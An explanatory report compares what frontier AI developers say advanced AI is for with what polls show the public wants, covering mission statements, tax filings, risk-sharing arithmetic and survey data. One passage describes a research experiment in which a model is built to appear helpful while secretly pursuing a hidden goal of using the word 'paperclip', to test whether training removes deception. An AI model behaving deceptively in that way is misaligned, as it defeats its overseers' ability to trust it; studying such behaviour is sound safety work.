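# Why AI developers and the public may want different things from advanced AI

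## What counts as a developer's aim and as the public's interest

A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The people who run these companies decide what the systems can do, how long to test them, and who may use them and when. Most of the people whose work, health care, schooling or safety the systems affect have no part in those decisions. How much this matters depends on how far developers and the public want the same things. Both "what a company wants" and "what the public wants" can mean several things, so they need defining before anyone can compare them.

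Developers describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match or exceed people across most intellectual work, while superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think superintelligence may come soon after AGI, because AI systems could help design better AI systems, which could then help design even better ones. They think the coding agents AI engineers now rely on are arguably an early form of this.

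People define AGI differently, and *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) collects some examples. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that the definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI. A few examples can't establish a motive, and the profit test has a more ordinary explanation, since a contract, unlike a charter, needs a number that lawyers on both sides can check. Still, the definitions cover different systems, because a system could earn $100 billion by doing one job very well, or be able to do nearly every job and still might earn nothing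 if its owner gave it away.

### Official and operative goals

In 1961 the American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative ones. Official goals are the purposes it states in charters, filings and speeches, while operative goals are the ones its spending, hiring and hard choices show it is pursuing.

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 management article, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". Such goals leave open how they will be achieved and which takes priority when two conflict. Kerr's example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. Almost nobody objects to it until it becomes an operative goal, which has to specify where the money comes from and which other goals go without. Kerr adds that American voters supposedly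 want such candour from politicians but typically withhold their votes from those who supply it. A vague mission statement is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, because the vagueness is partly a response to how audiences treat specific statements.

An organization's stated goals can differ widely from the goals it actually pursues. *Organizations*, a set of encyclopedia articles by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, describes a hospital Perrow studied, where control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The official account of the hospital's work changed only gradually, but its policies changed a great deal. It had served poor Jewish patients and came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles, research displaced some of the teaching, and it began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals after previously avoiding such competition. This could have happened without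 anyone lying, because a statement such as "we treat the sick, teach and do research" would have stayed true throughout.

However, a budget alone doesn't show an organisation's operative goals because, as Perrow recognised, any goal can also be a means to a further goal. When an American polio charity took up other diseases, one observer could say that its goal had changed. Another could say that only the means had changed, and that the goal had always been to research disease, keep the organisation alive, or keep its executives in positions of prestige. Similarly, the leaders of an AI company that puts most of its effort into revenue may want the money itself or the research it pays for. The company's accounts look the same either way until the two goals conflict.

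### Why a company has no single mind

So far this report has treated "the company" as one agent with one set of aims, which is convenient but inaccurate. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces this objection to Richard Cyert and James March, who wrote in 1963, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." March described the firm as a political coalition and its executive as a broker between groups whose interests conflict.

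The broker has to give coalition members reasons to stay, many of which are promises about policy. Gibbons imagines a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise ends a dispute and changes the school's purpose.

The founders of an AI company may want to reach AGI before anyone else does. Employees may want interesting problems, safety research, or shares that rise in value, and often want all three. Investors want a return. A partner that rents out computing power wants a large and steady customer, and a government may want military advantage, tax revenue, or calm voters. Each of them can withhold something the company needs. If the chief executive promises a research team a fixed share of the computers, or promises an investor a launch by spring, keeping that promise becomes one of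 the company's aims, even if no one at the company would have chosen all of those aims together.

In the articles by Blau and colleagues, Perrow sorts the goals of organisations into six kinds, and investors' returns are only one of them. System goals, such as growth, market share and survival, can override profit. Derived goals are the uses people make of the power an organisation gains while pursuing its other goals, from backing a political position to raising the status of its leaders. According to Cyert and March, a firm with money to spare can serve many goals at once, but a leaner year forces it to drop some. A safety team that thrives while investment is plentiful is therefore weaker evidence of the company's priorities than one that survives a bad year. The balance between goals can also shift when a new investor arrives or a group of researchers leaves, even if nobody changes their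 mind.

### What people want and what is good for them

What the public wants from AI can mean its preferences, which are what people say or show they want, or its interests, which are what would make their lives go better, whether or not they ask for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives several reasons not to treat preferences as decisive. People want things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or a strong bias towards the present. They have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little and appear content in a survey.

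*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything they value. Similarly, rising use of a chatbot is good evidence that its users prefer having it, but weak evidence that they are better off, and no evidence of how it affects people who don't use it.

Gabriel sees a good deal in favour of focusing on people's interests instead of their preferences, because most people accept a core of well-being that includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships with others. But a list of interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's against another's, or whether people not yet born count. Anyone who wants to overrule the public can also appeal to the public's interest. A developer could release a product most people oppose, or a government could ban one most people enjoy, and claim that people will be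 glad of it later. Gabriel worries about people imposing their values on others through powerful technology, and looks instead for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a workable middle position, which treats preferences as proxies for people's values. On this view, what people say they want from AI is evidence about their interests. The evidence is stronger when they know the subject and live with the results, and weaker when the question is remote. Anyone who claims that the public's interest conflicts with its wishes needs separate evidence, such as measurements of how people fared or what they came to think once they knew more. Even if the claim is correct, overriding people's wishes reduces their autonomy, which is one of the things that make a life go well.

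The public also includes people who want different things for good reasons. A patient with a fatal illness has more to gain from fast medical research than a healthy student does. A translator may lose work to the same system that makes a small exporter's business possible. One person can also have conflicting interests, as when that translator falls ill and stands to gain from faster research. A developer's aims may fit one of these groups well and another badly, so saying that a developer is for or against the public usually leaves out which part of the public is meant.

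### Four ways for aims to part

Suppose a developer has finished training a model more capable than any on sale. Early tests found some worrying behaviour but no proof of danger. The developer can release the model now or test it for another year. The developer and the public might disagree about which to do because they have different goals, weigh shared goals differently, stand to receive different shares of the gains and losses, or have different beliefs about what will happen.

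In the simplest case, a developer and the public want different things. The people running the developer may want to be first, for the money or for a place in history. A hospital that wants a better diagnostic tool has no reason to care which company makes it, and test results won't change that. A year's delay might hurt the hospital too, but the hospital loses nothing just because a particular company isn't first.

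Developers and the public can want the same goods but rank them differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers an extreme case, a superintelligence that might cure ageing and might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also cites his 2003 result that very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction and future generations count. Survival matters in both arguments, but they give different weight to people who don't yet exist.

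People who agree about everything else can still want different things if they get different shares of the gains and losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a system now would earn the company an extra $2 billion and be worth $1 billion to its customers. Release would also carry a 1 percent chance of a failure costing $500 billion in all, which a year of testing would prevent. The expected loss is $5 billion and the total gain is $3 billion, so people as a whole do better if the company waits. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than its $2 billion gain, so it releases. The other $4 billion of expected loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the price doesn't reflect.

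Developers' fear of death doesn't necessarily align their aims with the public's interest. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that taking risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

Unequal shares of benefit and blame can also make a developer too cautious. If a model would mostly help clinics that can't pay for it, but the company would take all the blame for wrong diagnoses, the company might hold it back even though the public would want it released. Kerr describes a similar pressure on doctors, who often label healthy people sick because missing an illness brings guilt and lawsuits, while a false alarm is much safer for the doctor.

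Bostrom's model shows how much different beliefs can change the case for launching superintelligence. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold drops to a third.

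Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 percent risk of dying during a one-year wait. If the risk of catastrophe today is 10 percent, waiting raises that person's life expectancy only if the year's testing brings the risk below about 7.8 percent. If the risk today is already below about 2.4 percent, waiting never raises life expectancy, even if testing would remove the risk completely. Two people with identical values can therefore reach opposite answers when today's risk is 10 percent, because one who expects testing to reduce it to 5 percent should wait and one who expects 9 percent should launch. Nobody knows how to measure the risk precisely enough to settle such a disagreement.

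These calculations measure life expectancy and leave out much else, including people's wish that their children and their world outlast them. They also concern a far larger step than releasing an ordinary new model. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for hurrying, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and takes seriously the prospect that AI will kill him before he is 65, so the disagreement seems to stem at least partly from different beliefs about the risk.

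In practice the four kinds of difference occur together, and they divide the public as well. On the same assumptions, a gravely ill person with five years left is better off with a launch now, at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even if another year of testing would remove the risk entirely. Someone with 60 years left is better off waiting if that year of testing brings the risk below about 8.6 percent. The two may agree on every probability, but a year's delay harms the ill person far more.

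### What would count as evidence

Most of what a developer does reveals little about its aims, because the same action usually serves both its own interests and the public's. A more accurate model, for example, pleases customers, investors and the public. A developer's choices reveal more when pursuing its stated purpose would mean losing money, time or standing. If tests find a serious fault and informed outsiders ask for a delay, but the company releases the model on schedule anyway, that is some evidence that its aims differ from the public's interest. One such release might be an honest mistake about the risk, but a series of them that all benefit the company financially is harder to explain that way.

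What a company rewards matters too. Kerr lists firms that hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, and firms that hope to hear bad news early but reward good news whether or not it is true. An AI developer that pays bonuses for launches and nothing for finding faults would be another example. Rewards alone don't prove much, though. Kerr reports that psychiatrists who assessed elderly or disabled people for the courts in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence, and that 570 of the 598 cases completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Perhaps few people bring such a case without good cause, and a county that paid a flat fee might have produced much the same verdicts. The higher fee gave psychiatrists a reason to find incapacity, but without that comparison we can't tell whether it affected the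 verdicts.

Evidence that a developer's aim matches the public's interest has to meet the same standard. It would include a developer voluntarily giving up a launch date or a large customer for a purpose that people outside the company share. Giving up a launch date can also bring good publicity, so repeated sacrifices that attract no attention are stronger evidence, as is submitting to an outside check that the company can't later cancel. On the public's side, the evidence would be that users and non-users of the product both fare well and still approve of it once they know more about it.

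A developer can serve the public's interest without aiming to. A firm that cares only about profit will still make a reliable product if unreliable ones drive customers away. The public benefits as long as customers can notice faults and switch to a competitor.

When a developer's aims differ from the public's, asking what would change the decision helps show why. If a new test result brings the two sides to agree, they had different beliefs. If the company decides to wait once it has to pay for all the damage, it was willing to go ahead because it bore only a small share of the loss. A disagreement about how much weight to give different outcomes can remain after both changes, and so can a company's wish to be first. Those differences call for a bargain or a rule, since more testing won't settle them.

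## What developers say advanced AI is for

Most frontier developers have a short official mission statement, and most of these share the basic aim of making AI good for humanity. The statements differ on what AI should do for people and who should control it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written their missions into documents with some legal force, so the exact wording matters more than it would in a website slogan.

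In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It hopes to do this by building AGI, but promised to also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) instead described the mission as building AGI.

OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Companies and trustees normally owe it to identifiable people who can sue. Because humanity can't sue, the promise relied in practice on OpenAI's own staff and directors, and on the state officials who supervise charities.

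Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed with the US securities regulator in October before selling shares to the public, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI so that humanity benefits in the long term. Anthropic calls this the "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Anthropic also warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve this purpose, but companies selling shares warn investors about nearly every risk, so the warning doesn't indicate that Anthropic has doubts.

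Both statements are vague in the way Perrow described. A company that released a system early to save patients and one that held it back for ten years could each claim to be acting responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Other documents and speeches give a better idea of what the companies want AI to do.

### What the AI is meant to deliver

Developers most often promise scientific discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has for years described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins. The company gave away more than 200 million of these predictions, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. In this case the company did what it promised, although the free predictions also brought it a great deal of prestige.

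OpenAI puts more weight on general abundance. Its *AI for human agency* forecasts double-digit growth in gross domestic product, along with affordable health care and rapid scientific progress. An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, while one growing at 2 percent takes about 35. Anthropic's co-founders hope to "bring forth an age of miracles", according to their prospectus, as quoted in CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026).

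Meta's official goal is to give power to individuals. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg proposed that everyone should have a superintelligence to help them pursue whatever they value in their own lives. He contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, whom he didn't name. He wrote that they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on a dole.

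OpenAI's leaders now sound much like him. *Built for broad benefit*, by its chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), lists a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three main goals. The French developer Mistral also wants to put AI in everyone's hands, partly by releasing models that anyone can download and run, but it doesn't think this requires AGI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist.

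Microsoft wants powerful AI with firm limits. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would solve particular problems and always serve people. His examples were a companion for everyone, better medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy. He rejected unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy, whereas OpenAI's Charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition that covers any system "generally smarter than humans". Suleyman could accept that definition, since a system can be smarter than people and still act only when asked.

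Two developers describe their purpose as gaining knowledge. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, describes its work as unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Neither developer says in its statement of purpose who should benefit. Musk has argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But people sometimes harm what they find interesting, as some researchers do when they experiment on mice.

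No major developer gives automating paid work as its purpose, but the idea appears in definitions and market estimates. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by how well it does people's jobs. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's S-1 in effect sized the company's market at $40 trillion by estimating the value of the work the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. With that estimate, Anthropic tells investors that its revenue would come from work people are now paid to do. This doesn't show that Anthropic plans to replace those workers, since a company can also earn money from accounting by selling a tool that makes accountants faster.

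Finally, some developers believe AI will be safer if careful people build it first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing papers. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument in its Charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

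Vox gives the example of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who in 2023 was trying to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, the company's AI model. The model would appear to serve the user while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. The experiment requires a model capable of deception, so it is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to capable models, but a much weaker one for selling those models or for training a more capable one before anybody else does.

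### Where the purposes conflict

A developer can hold several of these purposes at once, as OpenAI does, but it may have to choose when they conflict. Wide access and caution conflict most directly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible because he fears a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He also expects that some models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. His main answer is to strengthen society's defences, for example with countermeasures that work against any pathogen, but he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. He does not say how many people would lose access or for how long.

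Having careful developers lead AI development also means that only a few people lead it. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI laboratories. Following that principle would sometimes require OpenAI to accept a public decision it considers reckless or foolish. This will be as hard for Anthropic as for OpenAI, because each company's reason for existing is that it is more careful than others.

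Empowerment and automation are harder to separate than the statements suggest. Altman and Pachocki write that they don't want to automate everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In its Charter, their company, OpenAI, looks forward to systems that outperform people at most valuable work. The two positions are consistent, because people don't have to give a machine every job it can do. But OpenAI's customers will mostly make that choice, and an employer who can get better work for less money has an obvious reason to automate. OpenAI's preference will have little effect unless the company limits what it sells or persuades governments to change what employers gain from automating.

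### How OpenAI's tax filings changed

Mission statements change too, and OpenAI's tax filings record some of the changes. As a charity, OpenAI had to describe its mission every year on the public Form 990. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the statements for 2016 to 2024 and points out that the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also lists all six versions, which amount to five changes rather than the six in the title.

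| Tax years | What the mission contained |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely and evenly; build AI as part of a larger community and share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The larger community and the open sharing disappear |
| 2020 | "As a whole" disappears |
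| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and deploy safe AI responsibly, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022–2023 | "Benefits humanity" becomes "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Before OpenAI began publishing less of its research, it wrote in its Charter that it was publishing most of it but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. OpenAI may have been sincere about these reasons even though publishing less also suited it, since secrecy helps a company with competitors.

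OpenAI's filings described its mission as free of any need to generate a financial return long after that had stopped being true of the business. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* recounts that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and promised Microsoft a share of future profits of up to 100 times its initial investment. By 2024 Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion, yet OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) still described the mission this way. Removing that language arguably made the filing more accurate. Perrow saw the same order of events at his hospital, where policies changed first and the official account changed later.

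The removal of "safely" has attracted the most criticism. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who noticed the deletion, sees it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word, but only those for 2022 and 2023 did. Filings before 2022 promised safe AI in different words, so the filing for 2024 is the first that doesn't mention safety.

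Deleting "safely" is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives than Ebrahim suggests. The new sentence is essentially the mission from the 2018 Charter, which Brockman and Sutskever used in *The OpenAI Mission* on the day OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. For years, the mission on OpenAI's tax forms differed from the one it used elsewhere, and it eventually kept the shorter one. Neither adding "safely" in 2022 nor later removing it is good evidence that the company's level of care changed. Anthropic's Company Purpose doesn't contain "safe" or "safely" either, only "responsible". Willison (2026) found that Anthropic has also edited its purpose. In 2021 it promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which it soon replaced with humanity's long-term benefit.

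Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The company says it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. This explains why the sentence is shorter, but not why the filing leaves out safety, which OpenAI says was still part of the plan.

Ebrahim has a better argument about accountability. Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI become a more conventional for-profit company. The agreement requires the company's board to consider only the mission, not money, when it decides questions of safety and security. A director who wanted to delay a product would have a stronger case if the mission mentioned safety. Because it doesn't, another director could reply that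 humanity benefits from having the product sooner.

The same edit also dropped OpenAI's promise, in place until 2023, that the benefits of AI would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The new wording, "all of humanity", still implies that the benefits will be shared widely, but not that they will be shared evenly. If AI made a few people enormously rich and everybody else slightly better off, it would satisfy the new mission but not the old one.

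### AI that does AI research

Beyond benefiting humanity, OpenAI and Anthropic now have the more specific goal of getting AI systems to do AI research. Altman and Pachocki put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, ahead of accelerating the economy and building a personal AGI. They think that by March 2028, their target date, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, but Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure, so the figure needs an outside check.

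Altman and Pachocki justify the goal on safety grounds. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, is a hard research problem, and they believe their researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes to solve it in time. This is plausible, but a system able to do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable, and faster progress there leaves less time to solve alignment.

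Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 80 researchers making its systems more capable and 20 working on alignment, and that a dangerous level of capability is 800 researcher-years away. The company will reach that level in ten years, after 200 researcher-years of alignment work. If AI makes every researcher five times as productive, the company will reach it in two years, after the same amount of alignment work. Its safety research will be no further behind, but legislators, courts and everybody else will have had two years to prepare instead of ten.

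Automation helps with alignment in this example only if the company changes how it divides its effort, or if AI turns out to be better at alignment research than at other research. If the company split the faster research equally, it would reach the dangerous level in 3.2 years with 800 researcher-years of alignment work done, four times as much. Because the safety justification depends on the split, an outsider judging whether safety is the operative goal would need to know how much of the automated research goes to alignment, and whether that share rises as the systems improve. Anthropic measured the portion of research that Claude leads, which doesn't show either.

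Anthropic has given investors a more commercial reason. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who has long worried about AI risk, concludes that the core of the company's business plan is using AI to improve AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Companies file an S-1 to tell investors what could cost them money, so one would expect it to give a commercial reason. That reason and the one about safety may both be true. They would conflict if a company found that its automated researchers were making its models more capable much faster than they were making them safer, because safety would then be a reason to slow down even though the company might lose to its rivals by doing so.

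Altman and Pachocki partly anticipate this. They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety needs time to catch up, and they concede that the incentives created by commercial and national competition are hard to escape. But OpenAI gives up little by asking for such a body while none exists.

Among developers' other stated purposes, automated AI research best fits scientific discovery and abundance, because improving AI faster could lead to better medicine sooner. It does the least for personal empowerment. People could have useful AI of their own without any system that designs its successors, and faster development gives most people less say in what those successors are like.

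### What mission statements can prove

Mission statements help companies recruit as well as describe their aims. Anthropic's founders present their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage that helps the company hire talented people, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, newmoney's Greek report on the company's S-1. They also warn that competitive pressure, departures or rapid growth could pull the company away from its mission and damage the culture they think has made it succeed. Recruits who believe in the mission join the coalition that March described, and the company then has to keep them. If they would leave over a betrayal of the mission, then the mission affects what the company does, even if the founders never believed in it and used it only to recruit.

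What a developer says about its motives is weak evidence when its behaviour would make sense without them. Altman says that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity. A company that wanted only to dominate the market might buy just as much.

People outside a company can also use its mission to challenge its decisions. Charity Navigator's donor guide entry, *Openai Inc*, lists news reports from 2025 on OpenAI's plan to convert into a for-profit company. California was investigating the plan in January, former employees asked state attorneys general to block it in April, and OpenAI backed away from ending the nonprofit's control in May. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had already sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose. This sequence doesn't prove that the mission made OpenAI change course.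 But the attorneys general had power over the conversion because OpenAI held charitable assets for a stated purpose, and they would have had much less to enforce against a company that had only ever promised to make money.

A public benefit corporation's purpose is easier to ignore, because its board decides how to weigh that purpose against profit. The purpose mostly gives directors permission to put it ahead of profit. Anthropic's filing warns that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning will find it harder to complain if Anthropic gives up a profitable launch for safety, but the warning doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so.

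The Los Angeles Times compares the Company Purpose with "Don't be evil", the motto of Google's founders when their company went public in 2004. By 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had accused Google of deceiving people about their privacy, and a second case ended in a $22.5 million penalty. Google settled both without admitting wrongdoing. The agency could bring these cases because Google had given its users specific assurances about what it would do with their data. It could not have enforced a statement as general as the motto. This doesn't show that such statements are useless, because nobody knows whether Google would have behaved worse without one.

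## What the public wants from advanced AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. The pace was about right for 27 percent and too slow for 8 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workers.

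People tend to say that anything good on a pollster's list is important, so a high figure alone proves little. But these respondents rated some aims lower than others. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, two of the usual reasons for developing AI quickly.

Other pollsters got similar answers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In that survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent chose "not sure". The "about right" and "too slow" shares were lower than in the later AP-NORC poll, but the "too quickly" share was almost the same. Offering a "not sure" option therefore doesn't seem to reduce the share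 who think AI is advancing too quickly.

Democrats and Republicans both worry that AI is advancing too quickly, though the gap between them may have widened. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents held this view. In the September poll, about three quarters of Democrats did, but only about half of Republicans. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. The change could also come from differences between the two pollsters' methods.

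It is less clear what people have in mind when they answer. Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT and answers "too quickly" may object to cheating in schools or unwanted AI features, and hasn't given a view on superintelligence. Developers can fairly point this out, but then they can't claim that the public supports building superintelligence either.

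### Slower without stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults conducted on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more respondents worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China.

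Slowing down and staying ahead of China are hard to do together. Some respondents may want both countries to slow down, which the two governments would have to agree to. Others may want two things that conflict, as people often do when they don't have to choose.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that made registered voters choose between two approaches to AI. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. Most people therefore still choose caution when told what they might lose by it. The wording somewhat favored caution, though, because few people want to oppose being "careful". Support for caution would probably be lower if the question asked whether America should let China take the lead in exchange for more safety testing, but it isn't clear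 how much lower.

Medicine is a harder test, because delay harms the gravely ill most. Most people in the CBS survey hoped for new treatments and also wanted development to slow. Those wishes are consistent if people expect medical AI to continue while companies slow other AI development. That might be possible for a tool like AlphaFold, which does one scientific job, but it would be harder if the treatments came from the same general-purpose models that people want to slow down. We won't know how much people would give up for slower development until a pollster asks how many years' delay in a cancer drug they would accept for a given reduction in risk.

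The public and developers mostly agree on the benefits of advanced AI. Scientific discovery is the benefit developers promise most often and the one the public is most hopeful about. They differ more over how fast to develop AI and how much risk to accept.

### Where people worry less

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Since 2021, Pew has asked them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Always giving the negative answer first can bias responses, so Pew switched the order of the first two answers between respondents (Pew Research Center, 2026).

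In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. Its report *How People Around the World View AI* gives a median of 34 percent who were mainly concerned, 42 percent who were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent who were mainly excited. In the United States, 50 percent were mainly concerned, a share that only Italy matched. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19 percent were mainly concerned in India and 16 percent in South Korea. The National (2025) also lists Israel, Nigeria, Turkey and Japan among the least worried countries.

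Pew Research Center surveyed both South Koreans and Italians by telephone, so the survey method can't explain why Italians were about three times as likely to be mainly worried about AI. The method may have affected the results for India, where Pew interviewed people face to face, because people may sound more cheerful in person than on a web form.

Culture might explain some of the difference in concern between countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites the argument that the English word "intelligence" has historically been tied to domination, whereas the Japanese term for artificial intelligence also suggests wisdom, emotion and sociability. Japanese comics also gave readers a robot hero, Astro Boy, while Western films gave audiences the Terminator. But culture can't explain all of the difference, because Nigerians are also relatively unworried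 and American concern rose by 15 points in five years, faster than a culture usually changes.

These differences matter for companies that promise to benefit all of humanity. A developer that slowed down because most Americans wanted it to might disappoint people in Seoul or Delhi, who have much less say over American companies. But Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, not how fast companies should develop it, and people who aren't worried about AI can still see no need to hurry.

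### People who build AI and people who don't

The most direct evidence of a gap between AI developers and the public comes from surveys in which both groups answered the same questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts surveyed between August and October 2024.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
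|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
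| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

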